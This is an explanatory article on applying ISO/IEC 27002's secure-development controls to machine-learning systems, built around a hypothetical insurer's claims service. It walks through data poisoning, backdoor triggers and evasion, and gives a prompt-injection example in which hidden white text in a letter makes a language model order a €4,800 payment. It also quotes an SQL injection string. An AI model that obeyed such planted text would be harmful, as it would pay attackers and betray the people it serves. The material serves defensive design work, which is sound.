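# Secure software development under ISO/IEC 27002 and its extension to machine-learning systems

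## What the ISO controls ask for and what a machine-learning system adds

Secure software development means doing security work at every stage of making software, from requirements to maintenance, instead of inspecting the product once before release. ISO/IEC 27002 is a catalogue of information security controls published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A control is a measure that changes or maintains a risk, such as a lock, a password rule or a code review. The third edition, published in February 2022, lists 93 controls under four headings (organisational, people, physical and technological). The last ten, numbered 8.25 to 8.34, concern designing, writing, testing and changing software.

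Those ten controls fit software that people write line by line. Many systems now also contain a trained model, whose behaviour comes from examples and not from written instructions. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), India's word-for-word adoption of the standard, does not use the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in any of the ten. Control 8.16, on monitoring, does mention both, but as tools that can help a security team spot unusual activity. A team that builds a model under ISO/IEC 27002 therefore has to work out for itself which parts of the guidance apply.

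### Requirements in 27001, guidance in 27002

ISO/IEC 27002's companion, ISO/IEC 27001, sets the requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation handles its security risks. Certification bodies can certify an organisation against 27001. ISO explains on its page for 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), that the document offers best-practice recommendations and that no one can be certified against it.

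ISO/IEC 27001, which India has also adopted unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2023), lists all 93 controls from ISO/IEC 27002 in its Annex A. Each control is a single sentence with the verb "shall". ISO/IEC 27002 has the same sentences with "should", and adds a purpose and guidance to each. Secure coding takes one line in 27001 and more than two pages in 27002.

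The 93 controls are not all compulsory, despite the word "shall". Under clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 of 27001, an organisation first assesses its risks: what could happen to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information, how likely that is, how bad it would be and who owns the risk. It decides how to treat each risk and determines the controls it needs, which it may take from any source or design itself. It then checks them against Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing necessary. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reason for each, whether the organisation has implemented it, and the reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. The risk owners then approve a treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

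A firm that uses no outside developers can drop control 8.30, on outsourced development, with a sentence of explanation. It cannot drop the procedure, because an organisation that claims conformity may not exclude anything in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 27001. A certificate is good evidence that a firm runs the procedure, but rather indirect evidence that any particular defence works. The definition of a control in 27002 includes a note that controls may not always have the effect their users intended or assumed.

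### The ten development controls

| Control | Title | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 8.25 | Secure development life cycle | Set rules for secure development and follow them |
| 8.26 | Application security requirements | Write down and approve what the software must withstand before building or buying it |
| 8.27 | Secure system architecture and engineering principles | Design every system to stated security principles |
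| 8.28 | Secure coding | Write code in ways that avoid known weaknesses |
| 8.29 | Security testing in development and acceptance | Test security while building and again before release |
| 8.30 | Outsourced development | Direct and check the work of outside developers |
| 8.31 | Separation of development, test and production environments | Keep experiments away from the live system |
| 8.32 | Change management | Assess, authorise, test and record changes |
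| 8.33 | Test information | Choose test data with care and protect it |
| 8.34 | Protection of information systems during audit testing | Agree audits in advance so that they do not disrupt live systems |

Control 8.25 provides the framework for the other controls. It aims to ensure that people design and implement security within the development life cycle, and it lists ten things to consider, each with a reference to another control. These are separate environments for development, testing and production; secure coding guidelines for each programming language; security requirements in the specification and design phase; and checkpoints during the project. The rest are testing (regression tests, code scans and penetration tests), secure repositories for source code and configuration, security in version control, training, developers' ability to prevent, find and fix weaknesses, and licensing.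 If a supplier does the development, the organisation should obtain assurance that the supplier follows the same rules. The control also covers development inside office applications, scripts, browsers and databases, which on that reading includes the notebook in which a data scientist cleans a dataset.

Three further controls contain most of the technical guidance. The purpose of 8.27 is to make systems secure in their design, implementation and operation. An organisation writes down engineering principles, such as least privilege (every component gets only the access it needs), and applies them at every layer. This control also provides a basis for covering machine learning, since engineers should analyse new technology for security risks and review designs against known attack patterns. The purpose of 8.28 is to reduce the number of weaknesses in software by writing it securely. The purpose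 of 8.29 is to check whether an application or a piece of code meets its security requirements when it goes into live use.

A table at the back of the Bureau of Indian Standards text matches the controls to those in the 2013 edition and shows that some are recent. Control 8.25 descends from a 2013 control called "Secure development policy". Control 8.27 replaces 14.2.5, "Secure system engineering principles", and adds "architecture" to the title. Secure coding has no counterpart in the 2013 edition.

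### Where the life cycle came from

Secure coding was a much older industrial practice than that. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace it at Microsoft to the Code Red worm of July 2001. The worm exploited an error in a single line of code that ran by default in the company's web server. The line allowed a buffer overflow, in which input too long for its allotted memory overwrites adjacent memory. In January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. This work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which became mandatory company policy in 2004, according to Microsoft's *Security Series #2*.

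*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) is an insider account of Microsoft's SDL. A security adviser joins each product team at the requirements stage. During design, the team identifies what each component must protect, which interfaces an attacker could use to reach it, and how likely harm is. During implementation, developers follow coding standards, scan the source code with analysis tools, test the program with malformed input and review one another's work. Once the software is functionally complete, a "security push" adds further review and testing. Before release, a central team independent of the developers carries out a Final Security Review. Lipner and Howard acknowledge that the security push comes at this stage because the products of early 2002 happened to have reached it, and that the final review cannot feasibly find every remaining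 flaw.

The approach seems to have worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who also worked at Microsoft, write that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of SQL Server. These are before-and-after counts for a company's own products, so they cannot separate the SDL's effect from that of other changes between versions, but the 91% drop is hard to attribute entirely to those changes. By 2020, 122 organisations used the SDL in some form.

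Machine learning had meanwhile spread through the same kind of company, and Siva Kumar and colleagues studied whether security practice had followed. They interviewed 28 organisations, 18 with more than 1,000 employees and 10 smaller ones. Twenty-two worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each organisation they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Every organisation knew the SDL. Three secured their machine-learning systems, 22 did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28, apparently by adding those three to the 22.

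Only five of the 28 organisations interviewed had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, whose daily worries were targeted phishing and malware, said that such attacks looked "futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch came hardened against attacks on models, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company, but the interviewers found no basis for that expectation. Ten organisations said that data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data, would hurt them most, while two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. The ranking is only rough because the printed votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had one vote.

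The sample had no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also leaned towards security-sensitive firms, which, if anything, should have made the picture look better than it was. The interviews are now dated, because they predate the language models that companies have since connected to their mail, documents and payment systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to help amend the SDL for machine learning, and six years later Microsoft (2026) announced such an extension. It covers threat modelling for AI, monitoring, the protection of AI memory, identities and access rights for agents (models that act through tools), the publishing of models, and shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft mostly listed topics, with guidance to follow, but was definite that training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) need protection equivalent to that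 of source code.

### A claims service and its pipeline

A hypothetical insurer illustrates the reason for that statement. Its claims service has three parts. The first is ordinary software, a web form through which customers file claims and a database that stores them. The second is an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories. It rates the damage in photos of vehicles, and the insurer retrains it every month on photos that customers have sent in. The third is a language model that summarises letters and can request payments. The insurer downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for others to use, and fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on the insurer's own material.

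The classifier comes out of a machine-learning pipeline, the chain of steps that collects data and trains, tests, releases and retrains a model. Each month the insurer gathers the new photos and the damage grade that a human assessor gave each vehicle. A script discards duplicates and unreadable pictures, resizes the rest and sets some aside for testing. A second script trains the model on the remainder. The team measures how often the new model agrees with the assessors on the test photos and, if the result is good enough, copies the model's weights file to the live service. The classifier then rates new claims, and a month later their photos go into the next round of training.

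Another organisation collected the data for the language model and did the main training, and the insurer saw neither. The insurer fine-tunes the model, evaluates it and connects it to the payment system.

Now compare two rules. In the web form, a developer has written that any claim above €5,000 goes to a human assessor. A colleague can read that line, check it against the policy, and look up who last changed it. The classifier also behaves as if it followed rules (a cracked headlight on its own usually gets a low rating, say), but no one wrote them and no file contains them in readable form. The model is a function f(x, θ), where x is the photo and θ stands for the weights, often millions of them. Training looks for the θ that makes the average error over all n training photos as small as possible:

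minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the grade the assessor gave photo i, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves further from that grade. The training script contains this formula and a procedure for adjusting θ in small steps, but nothing about headlights. Everything the classifier has learned about vehicles came from the pairs of photos and grades. Each pair contributes a term to the sum, so anyone who can supply a photo has some influence over the weights.

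Even a flawless training script doesn't show a reviewer how the model will rate a given car, and the classifier's behaviour can change every month while the source code stays the same. To fix a wrong rating, the team has to change the data or the training and run the pipeline again, because there is no line of code to correct as there would be in ordinary software. Microsoft gives the example of an attacker who poisons a login model's training data so that the model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a skeleton key. A review of the login code would not reveal the problem. The language model is also open to prompt injection, in which it follows text in a letter as if the insurer had written it, because its instructions and the letters it summarises are both plain text.

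The ISO controls fit this pipeline unevenly. The scripts are ordinary code, so all of 8.25 applies to them. However, the secure repositories in its guidance are for source code and configuration, which do not include a folder of 200,000 photos. 8.32 covers changes to information systems, which plainly include a new file of weights. Under 8.29, a test plan should state inputs and expected outputs. This works for the web form, where each input has a right answer, but less well for the classifier, where the team can only expect a rate of agreement over many photos. A remark under 8.28 comes closest to a provision for models. A critical application can check that the output of a complex algorithm lies within safe bounds before using it, and the checking code is simple enough for people to prove correct. A fixed ceiling on payment requests, in ordinary code outside the language model, would be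 such a check.

### The NIST profile for AI models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further than ISO/IEC 27002 in adapting development practice to models. Its general guide, the *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, sorts practices into four groups: prepare the organisation, protect the software, produce well-secured software and respond to vulnerabilities. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which NIST numbers SP 800-218A, supplements that guide for organisations that produce models, build systems on them or buy such systems. A long table breaks each practice into tasks and gives each task a priority (high, medium or low) and, where models call for something extra, recommendations, considerations or notes. New entries include a practice of confirming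 the integrity of training data before use and a task of protecting weights from unauthorised access and change. The supplement covers only cybersecurity risks and excludes deployment, operation and most of data governance. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that developers can version and reproduce the source code that defines a model, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers cannot track every aspect of collection, processing and training. They advise applying secure practices fully where possible and as far as possible elsewhere, and documenting the parts that remain uncovered.

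The insurer is a system producer for its language model, and it also does part of a model producer's work because it fine-tunes the weights. The damage classifier is outside the profile's stated subject because it is neither generative nor a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses), but the profile's tasks on data and weights still largely apply to it.

If the insurer seeks certification, its Statement of Applicability must list the ten development controls, with reasons. No control in Annex A mentions the risk that a customer's photo might corrupt next month's classifier, so the insurer has to design its own control or borrow one from Booth and colleagues, such as checking training data before use. ISO/IEC 27001 allows this because Annex A is expressly not exhaustive. But the insurer will add the control only if someone identifies the photos as a possible route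 of attack during the risk assessment. Otherwise, the Statement of Applicability will look complete even though the control is missing.

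## Setting security requirements and modelling threats

An application's security requirements come from a risk assessment. Under control 8.26, an organisation should identify, specify and approve these requirements whenever it develops or buys an application, with help from information security specialists. ISO/IEC (2022) list sixteen kinds of requirement to include where they apply. They include the level of trust needed in a user's identity, the classification of the information the application processes, access to data and functions, and input validation. Others cover control over who sees the output, logging, error messages and resilience against attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types text into a form and the database runs it as part of a command.

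Most of the list translates easily into requirements for the insurer's web form. For instance, customers must log in before they see a claim. Two items matter more for the language model than the drafters probably intended. One is automated controls, such as approval limits and dual approvals, which the insurer can place between the model and the payment system. The other is restrictions on free-text fields. ISO/IEC recommend these because people may type personal data into the fields, and the organisation then stores that data without control. If a language model reads such a field, a stranger can also use it to give the model instructions, a risk that control 8.26 does not mention.

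The list does not help identify the threats behind the requirements. Control 8.28 includes threat modelling among the steps to take before coding but does not specify a method.

### Threat modelling with STRIDE

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation is protecting, who might attack it, and what that attacker knows and can do. The standard method for ordinary software is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat.

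| Threat | Property at stake | Example in the claims service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone files a claim from another customer's account |
| Tampering | Integrity | SQL injection changes the amount of a claim |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies having withdrawn a claim, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer changes the claim number in the web address and reads a stranger's file |
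| Denial of service | Availability | A script uploads huge photos until the form stops responding |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer gains an assessor's rights and approves their own claim |

The team first draws a data-flow diagram showing the outside parties (such as customers), the processes that handle data, the places that store it, and an arrow for each movement of data between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people control or that have different rights. An obvious example is the boundary between a customer's browser and the web form.

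Next, the team checks which of the six threats apply to each part of the diagram. By convention, it considers all six for a process, mainly tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a data store or an arrow, and spoofing and repudiation for an outside party. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and harm. Reading a stranger's file ranks high because it takes no skill and exposes personal data.

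Finally, the insurer defines a mitigation and a test for each threat it will not accept. To prevent a customer from opening a stranger's file, the server checks that the logged-in customer owns the claim. The test logs in as one customer, requests another customer's claim and passes only if the server refuses. Teams in a hurry tend to leave out the test, but without it nobody can tell later whether the mitigation works.

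### Describing an attacker on a model

Some attacks on models fit STRIDE well. Poisoning the training photos is tampering, and stealing the weights is information disclosure. But a team working through the six categories could easily miss an attack in which a customer sticks a printed pattern on a car door, photographs the car and gets too high a damage rating. The customer has logged in under their own name, changed none of the insurer's data and used only the rights that every customer has.

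NIST (2025) fills much of the gap with AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It treats predictive AI, such as the damage classifier, separately from generative AI, such as the language model, and classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Five kinds of attack matter most for the insurer:

- Poisoning happens during training. In the taxonomy it covers changes to the model itself as well as to the training data.
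- Evasion happens after release, when the attacker gives the model an adversarial example.
- Model extraction means querying a model to learn about its weights or design, often in order to build a copy.
- Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.
- Prompt injection reaches the language model through the text it reads, such as a customer's letter.

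Attackers aim to disrupt a service, make it give wrong results, or extract private information. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets round the limits a developer has put on a model. NIST lists prompt injection under all four goals, so a threat model that says only "prompt injection" is too vague. The insurer needs to write down what it fears an attacker could achieve with the letter, such as a payment.

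For predictive AI, the taxonomy lists attackers' capabilities under six headings: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data (the inputs to the released model), control of source code, the ability to query the model, and a "label limit", which means that the attacker cannot choose the labels on the training examples. An ordinary customer of the insurer sends photos that later become training data, but a human assessor grades them, so the label limit applies. The same customer can send another photo after the model's release. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, normally requires control of both training data and later inputs, and every policyholder has some control over both.

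Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, in a black-box attack they can at most send queries, and grey-box attacks fall in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. The classifier is a black box to customers. The language model is better described as a grey box, because the insurer's fine-tuned version is private but anyone can download the open-weight original and test a malicious letter on it.

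*ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is instead organised by the steps of an attack. Its July 2026 release groups specific techniques under 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Fourteen of these correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. The overlap suggests that much of the defence is conventional security work.

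ATLAS also rates each technique's maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realised, where realised means that attackers have used it in real incidents. Training data poisoning and model extraction are rated realised, while membership inference is rated only feasible. These ratings are useful for ranking threats, but they do not estimate how likely an attack is at a given firm. An insurer holding photos of accidents may care about membership inference well before anyone reports a real case.

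These catalogues change quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work, and a move to monthly releases. In November NIST (2026) issued a draft successor to AI 100-2 that concentrates on attacks on agents, with comments open until December 18. A proof that NIST (2026) announced in June, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, also supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. For the insurer, the monthly retraining is a good time to revisit the threat model.

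### Threats to the claims service

The NIST profile for AI models gives threat modelling high priority, as task PW.1.1. Booth and colleagues tell developers to include threats specific to models, and give these examples:

- poisoned training data
- harmful code or other unwelcome material in what enters or leaves the model
- prompts written to make the service stop responding
- attacks that arrive through a supplier
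- leaks of confidential information
- stolen model weights
- data pipelines that someone has set up wrongly

Evasion is not on the list by name, perhaps because the profile is about generative and foundation models. A team that relied on the profile alone might overlook the patterned car door, so the insurer should use it with AI 100-2.

The table below shows part of the insurer's threat model. It assumes that the web form shows customers the damage rating straight away.

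| Threat | Boundary crossed | Attacker's capability | Mitigation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Customer to web form | Types any text into the form | Keep customers' text separate from database commands | Scan the code for unsafe queries; submit known attack strings |
| Poisoned photos | Claims database to training folder | Supplies photos but not grades | Record each photo's origin; limit photos per customer; screen before training | Plant marked photos in a copy of the data and count how many the screening finds |
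| Altered photo raises the rating | Customer to classifier | Alters the photo or the car | Train for resistance; send larger claims to an assessor | Attack the model within a stated limit |
| Copying of the classifier | Classifier to customer | Sends many photos and collects the ratings | Limit queries per account | Run a script that should hit the limit |
| Membership inference | Classifier to customer | Sends a known photo and studies the answer | Show the grade without a confidence score | Try to tell training photos from unused ones, and compare with guessing |
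| Letter triggers a payment | Letter to language model to payment system | Writes any text; can rehearse on the public model | Payment ceiling and staff approval, enforced outside the model | Send letters with hidden payment requests |
| Malicious code in a downloaded model | Public repository to insurer | Publishes or alters a model file | Accept only file formats that cannot run code; verify the publisher's signature | Offer the loader a harmless file that breaks the rules |
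| Replaced weights | Training system to live service | Has stolen a staff member's access | Sign the weights file; require two people to approve a release | Swap in an unsigned file and check that the service rejects it |

The full threat model would need more rows, including ones for denial of service and misconfigured pipelines. The ranking depends as much on the insurer's other rules as on the attacks. Altering a photo is easy to try, but claims above €5,000 go to a human assessor, which limits the loss from each claim. Replacing the model's weights is much harder, but would affect every claim until somebody noticed.

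### Wording a requirement for a model

"The web form shall have no SQL injection" is a good requirement as it stands. A reviewer can check every query to see whether the code keeps customers' text separate from database commands. The requirement does not need to specify how skilled the attacker is, because this separation holds whatever the customer types.

Now take the equivalent for the classifier:

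> The damage classifier shall be robust against adversarial photos.

No test could clearly show whether a system meets this requirement. Every useful classifier makes some mistakes, and an attacker who may change a photo without limit can replace it with a picture of a wreck. The requirement needs a limit on the attacker's changes, a metric and an acceptable error rate.

Robust accuracy is the usual metric. It is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each within the stated limit. If A(xᵢ) stands for all permitted versions of photo xᵢ, and yᵢ for its correct grade, then for n photos:

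robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(x′, θ) = yᵢ for every x′ in A(xᵢ)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the classifier is right on every permitted version and 0 if a single one fools it. Researchers often define A by distance, for example by allowing no pixel value to change by more than ε. That is convenient for calculation but does not describe the insurer's attacker very well, since a sticker on a door changes a few pixels a great deal. NIST cite physical attacks of this kind, including printed spectacle frames that misled facial recognition. The limit therefore has to come from the threat model. A better version might read:

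> The test uses 2,000 photos that the classifier rates correctly. The attacker knows the model's design and weights, and may either change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 or cover up to 2% of the photo with a printed pattern. The attacker must not be able to raise the rating by one or more grades on more than 5% of the photos. The test team repeats the test before each monthly release, using attacks adapted to the current defences, and a model that fails does not go live.

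Adapted attacks are required because no test can try every permitted alteration. With a limit of 4, most pixel values have nine possible settings, and a photo has millions of pixel values. A test finds only the failures its attack can produce, so the true failure rate may be higher than the measured one. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked sound against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

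The figures in the example are invented, and no standards body will supply real ones. NIST declines to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends so much on the application. The insurer could start from its expected losses. If it expects 200 attempts a year and loses €1,500 to each one that succeeds, a 5% success rate costs €15,000 a year and a 40% rate costs €120,000.

That calculation assumes that attackers send photos at random, which is too optimistic. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test photos on it first and send only the ones that work. All 200 attempts then succeed, and the insurer loses €300,000. MITRE list this testing as a separate technique, "Verify Attack", and note that it may be hard to detect. A low failure rate still helps because it makes usable photos harder to find, but the insurer cannot treat 5% as the attacker's chance of success. The insurer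 also needs to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered photos, because NIST describe an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A classifier that gave every car the lowest grade could never be tricked into giving a higher one, but it would be inaccurate.

Sometimes the team can avoid specifying a rate by placing the requirement outside the model. "The language model shall resist prompt injection" has all the faults of the first version above. The team could instead write "No payment over €500 leaves without a claims handler's approval, whatever the model outputs", which is a property of ordinary code that a reviewer can check. Booth and colleagues similarly advise developers to consider whether a model is in a position to make significant security decisions without a human in the loop.

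### When the training data is missing from the diagram

Suppose the insurer's team draws a diagram of photos going from the customer to the web form and then to the classifier. The team leaves out the monthly copy from the claims database to the training folder, because it looks like routine maintenance and the insurer owns both ends. The diagram therefore shows neither that data flow nor a trust boundary across it. The web form checks that each upload is a valid image of a reasonable size, but it doesn't check how the photo might affect a model trained on it.

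If the arrow is missing from the diagram, there is no threat to rank, and so no requirement, mitigation or test. The omission is then hard to notice because later reviews check the system against its written requirements, which it meets. The acceptance test may also miss a backdoored classifier, because the classifier can rate ordinary photos correctly and the test photos may well not include the trigger.

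Months later, an assessor notices that cars with a certain sticker always get the highest rating. The team retrains the classifier from the same folder, and the fault comes back. Nobody asked for a record of which customer sent which training photo, so the team cannot identify the attacker's other photos. It must either inspect 200,000 photos or discard everything received after a guessed date.

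## Designing the architecture, and the problem of prompt injection

Control 8.27 concerns decisions a team makes before it writes code, such as which parts of a system can reach which others. ISO/IEC recommend that an organisation regularly review its written engineering principles and bind outside developers to them by contract. The principles should shape the business, data, application and technology layers. In the claims service, the rule that a handler approves larger payments belongs to the business layer. That rule gives no protection if, on the technology layer, the payment system carries out any request from the office network.

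ISO/IEC name eleven principles. Seven of them lead directly to decisions about the insurer's service:

| Principle | Meaning | Decision in the claims service |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | Several barriers, so that one failure is not enough | A large payment needs a handler's approval and must also pass a limit in the payment system |
| Default deny | Refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed | The payment system accepts only listed types of request from listed services |
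| Fail securely | A fault leaves the system in a safe state | If the classifier crashes, the claim goes to an assessor and no money leaves |
| Least privilege | Each component gets only the access it needs | The language model can read the claim it is working on, but no other |
| Least functionality | Leave out features that nobody needs | The model's server has no email program and no route to the internet |
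| Distrust of external input | Check whatever arrives from outside | The service compares a garage's electronic estimate with the damage rating |
| Assume breach | Plan for an attacker who is already inside | The payment log sits on a separate system that claims staff cannot alter |

The other four are security by design, security by default, security in deployment, and usability and manageability. Skipping the last one would be a mistake, because handlers soon stop reading an approval screen that interrupts them a hundred times a day.

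ISO/IEC also ask organisations to consider "zero trust", an approach in which an organisation does not trust a request merely because it comes from inside the network. The organisation assumes that attackers have already broken in, and verifies every access. It encrypts requests end to end and treats internal requests as if they came from the open internet. It grants least privilege, with access rules that take account of the user's identity, the device and the sensitivity of the data, and it always authenticates requesters and checks what they may do.

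The insurer's payment system therefore requires credentials from the language model's server, as it would from an unknown machine. An intruder elsewhere on the network then cannot order payments. But if text in a letter causes the model to request a payment, the request comes from the right server with genuine credentials, and zero trust in this form does not stop it.

Finally, reviewers examine the design for weaknesses and confirm that the team has specified the necessary controls and that these meet the requirements. If a security control falls short, for example because a safety requirement overrides it, ISO/IEC 27002 recommends that the organisation document the shortfall and formally acknowledge it. The insurer will need such a record for its language model.

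### Why a language model has no parameterised query

Suppose the web form looks up a claim by pasting the customer's text into a database command:

```
"SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '" + input + "'"
```

A customer who types `' OR '1'='1` turns this into a different command:

```
SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The added condition is always true, so the database returns every claim. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command and the customer's text separately:

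```
query("SELECT * FROM claims WHERE number = ?", input)
```

The database first determines the structure of the command, with a question mark in place of the value. It receives the customer's text afterwards, and the text cannot change that structure, so developers don't need a list of dangerous phrases. The database treats the quotation marks as part of the claim number, and the search finds no match.

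The language model receives its instructions and the letter as a single text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given all the earlier ones:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

Some of the tokens t₁ to tₖ come from the insurer and some from the customer, but the model processes them all with the same calculation. Developers can put markers around the customer's letter and train the model to ignore commands between them. However, the markers are also tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey commands in the letter. Neither guarantees that the letter is treated only as data, as the question mark placeholder does in a parameterized SQL query.

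David C (2025), technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C considers the comparison dangerous because people who know web security may expect a similar cure, and there may never be one. The article instead treats a language model as a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

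SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because companies had built databases into their websites before they adopted the remedy. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from language models, this time without a complete remedy.

### A hostile letter in a weak design

In a weak design, the insurer gives its language model one tool that can read any claim and another that can request a payment of any amount to any account. A customer uploads a letter about a scratched bumper. The letter also contains, in white type on a white page, a statement that an assessor has approved the claim and an instruction for the model to send €4,800 to a certain account.

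1. The web form confirms that the file is a valid document and stores it safely, using a parameterised query.
2. A script extracts the text, including the white type.
3. The service adds the text to the model's instructions, and the model calls the payment tool with the attacker's amount and account number.
4. The payment system checks the model's credentials, which are genuine, and pays.
5. The handler receives a summary that describes a scratched bumper and a settled claim.

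Every conventional check has worked. The amount is below the €5,000 at which a claim goes to a human assessor, and the attacker never accessed the payment system. David C's rule for judging such a design is to assume that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can. The insurer would presumably never let everyone who writes it a letter order payments, but this design comes close to doing so.

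Attacks of this type have worked on commercial products. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let one email make Microsoft Copilot send out files. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days, with Anthropic's Claude for Chrome among the targets. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for such attacks. "Indirect" means the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, as with the letter.

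### Limiting what the model can do

The simplest defence is a rule that David C takes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A customer may read their own claim but not order payments, so the same limits apply to the model while it reads the customer's letter.

The insurer should also treat everything the model writes after reading the letter as if the customer had written it. The service displays the summary as plain text, because a link or an embedded image can carry confidential data to an attacker's server. The payment tool should accept only a claim number, so that ordinary code can take the account from the customer's record and the account number in the letter has no effect.

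Human approval is an imperfect safeguard against prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in non-printing characters. A handler who sees only the model's summary may be relying on an account the attacker has manipulated. The insurer should therefore require approval only for important payments, and show the handler the letter, the amount and the source of the account number.

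Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on a stricter version of the privilege rule, which requires that untrusted text be unable to trigger any harmful action once a model has processed it. They describe six patterns that achieve this to different degrees. The table applies each pattern to the claims service.

| Pattern | How it works | Use in the claims service | What hostile text can still do |
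|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | A customer's question leads to one of ten help pages | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Summarise the letter, file the summary, notify the handler | Change the content of the summary |
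| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer, which a later step combines | Each call answers yes or no to whether a letter reports an injury, and code counts the answers | Falsify the answer for that letter |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reading model stores the repair cost, and the planning model passes it on unseen | Put a false cost in the store |
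| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | A program extracts the cost, compares it with the damage rating and notifies the handler | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The service removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | The model turns a question into a database search, then answers from the results alone | Influence the search |

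All six patterns make agents less flexible. An action selector cannot handle requests its developers did not foresee, and a fixed plan works badly when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this, and recommend building agents for specific applications and combining patterns. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to give reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model.

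### How CaMeL separates control from data

Willison (2023) proposed the dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Under this pattern, a hostile letter cannot choose which tool the planning model uses, but, as the table suggests, it can still change the data that goes into the tool. If the reading model has to find a bank account number, for example, the attacker can put their own in the letter.

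Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to close this gap. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. Suppose a handler asks the service to pay the repair cost in a customer's letter. The planning model, which has read only the handler's request, might write:

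```
letter = get_letter(claim)
details = ask_reading_model("Find cost and account", letter)
request_payment(details.account, details.cost)
```

The letter cannot add a fourth line, because the program exists before any model reads the letter. This protects the control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. To protect the data flow, an interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag, one for where a value came from and one for who may read it. Anything the program derives from a value inherits its tags, so the account number is tagged as coming from the customer's letter.

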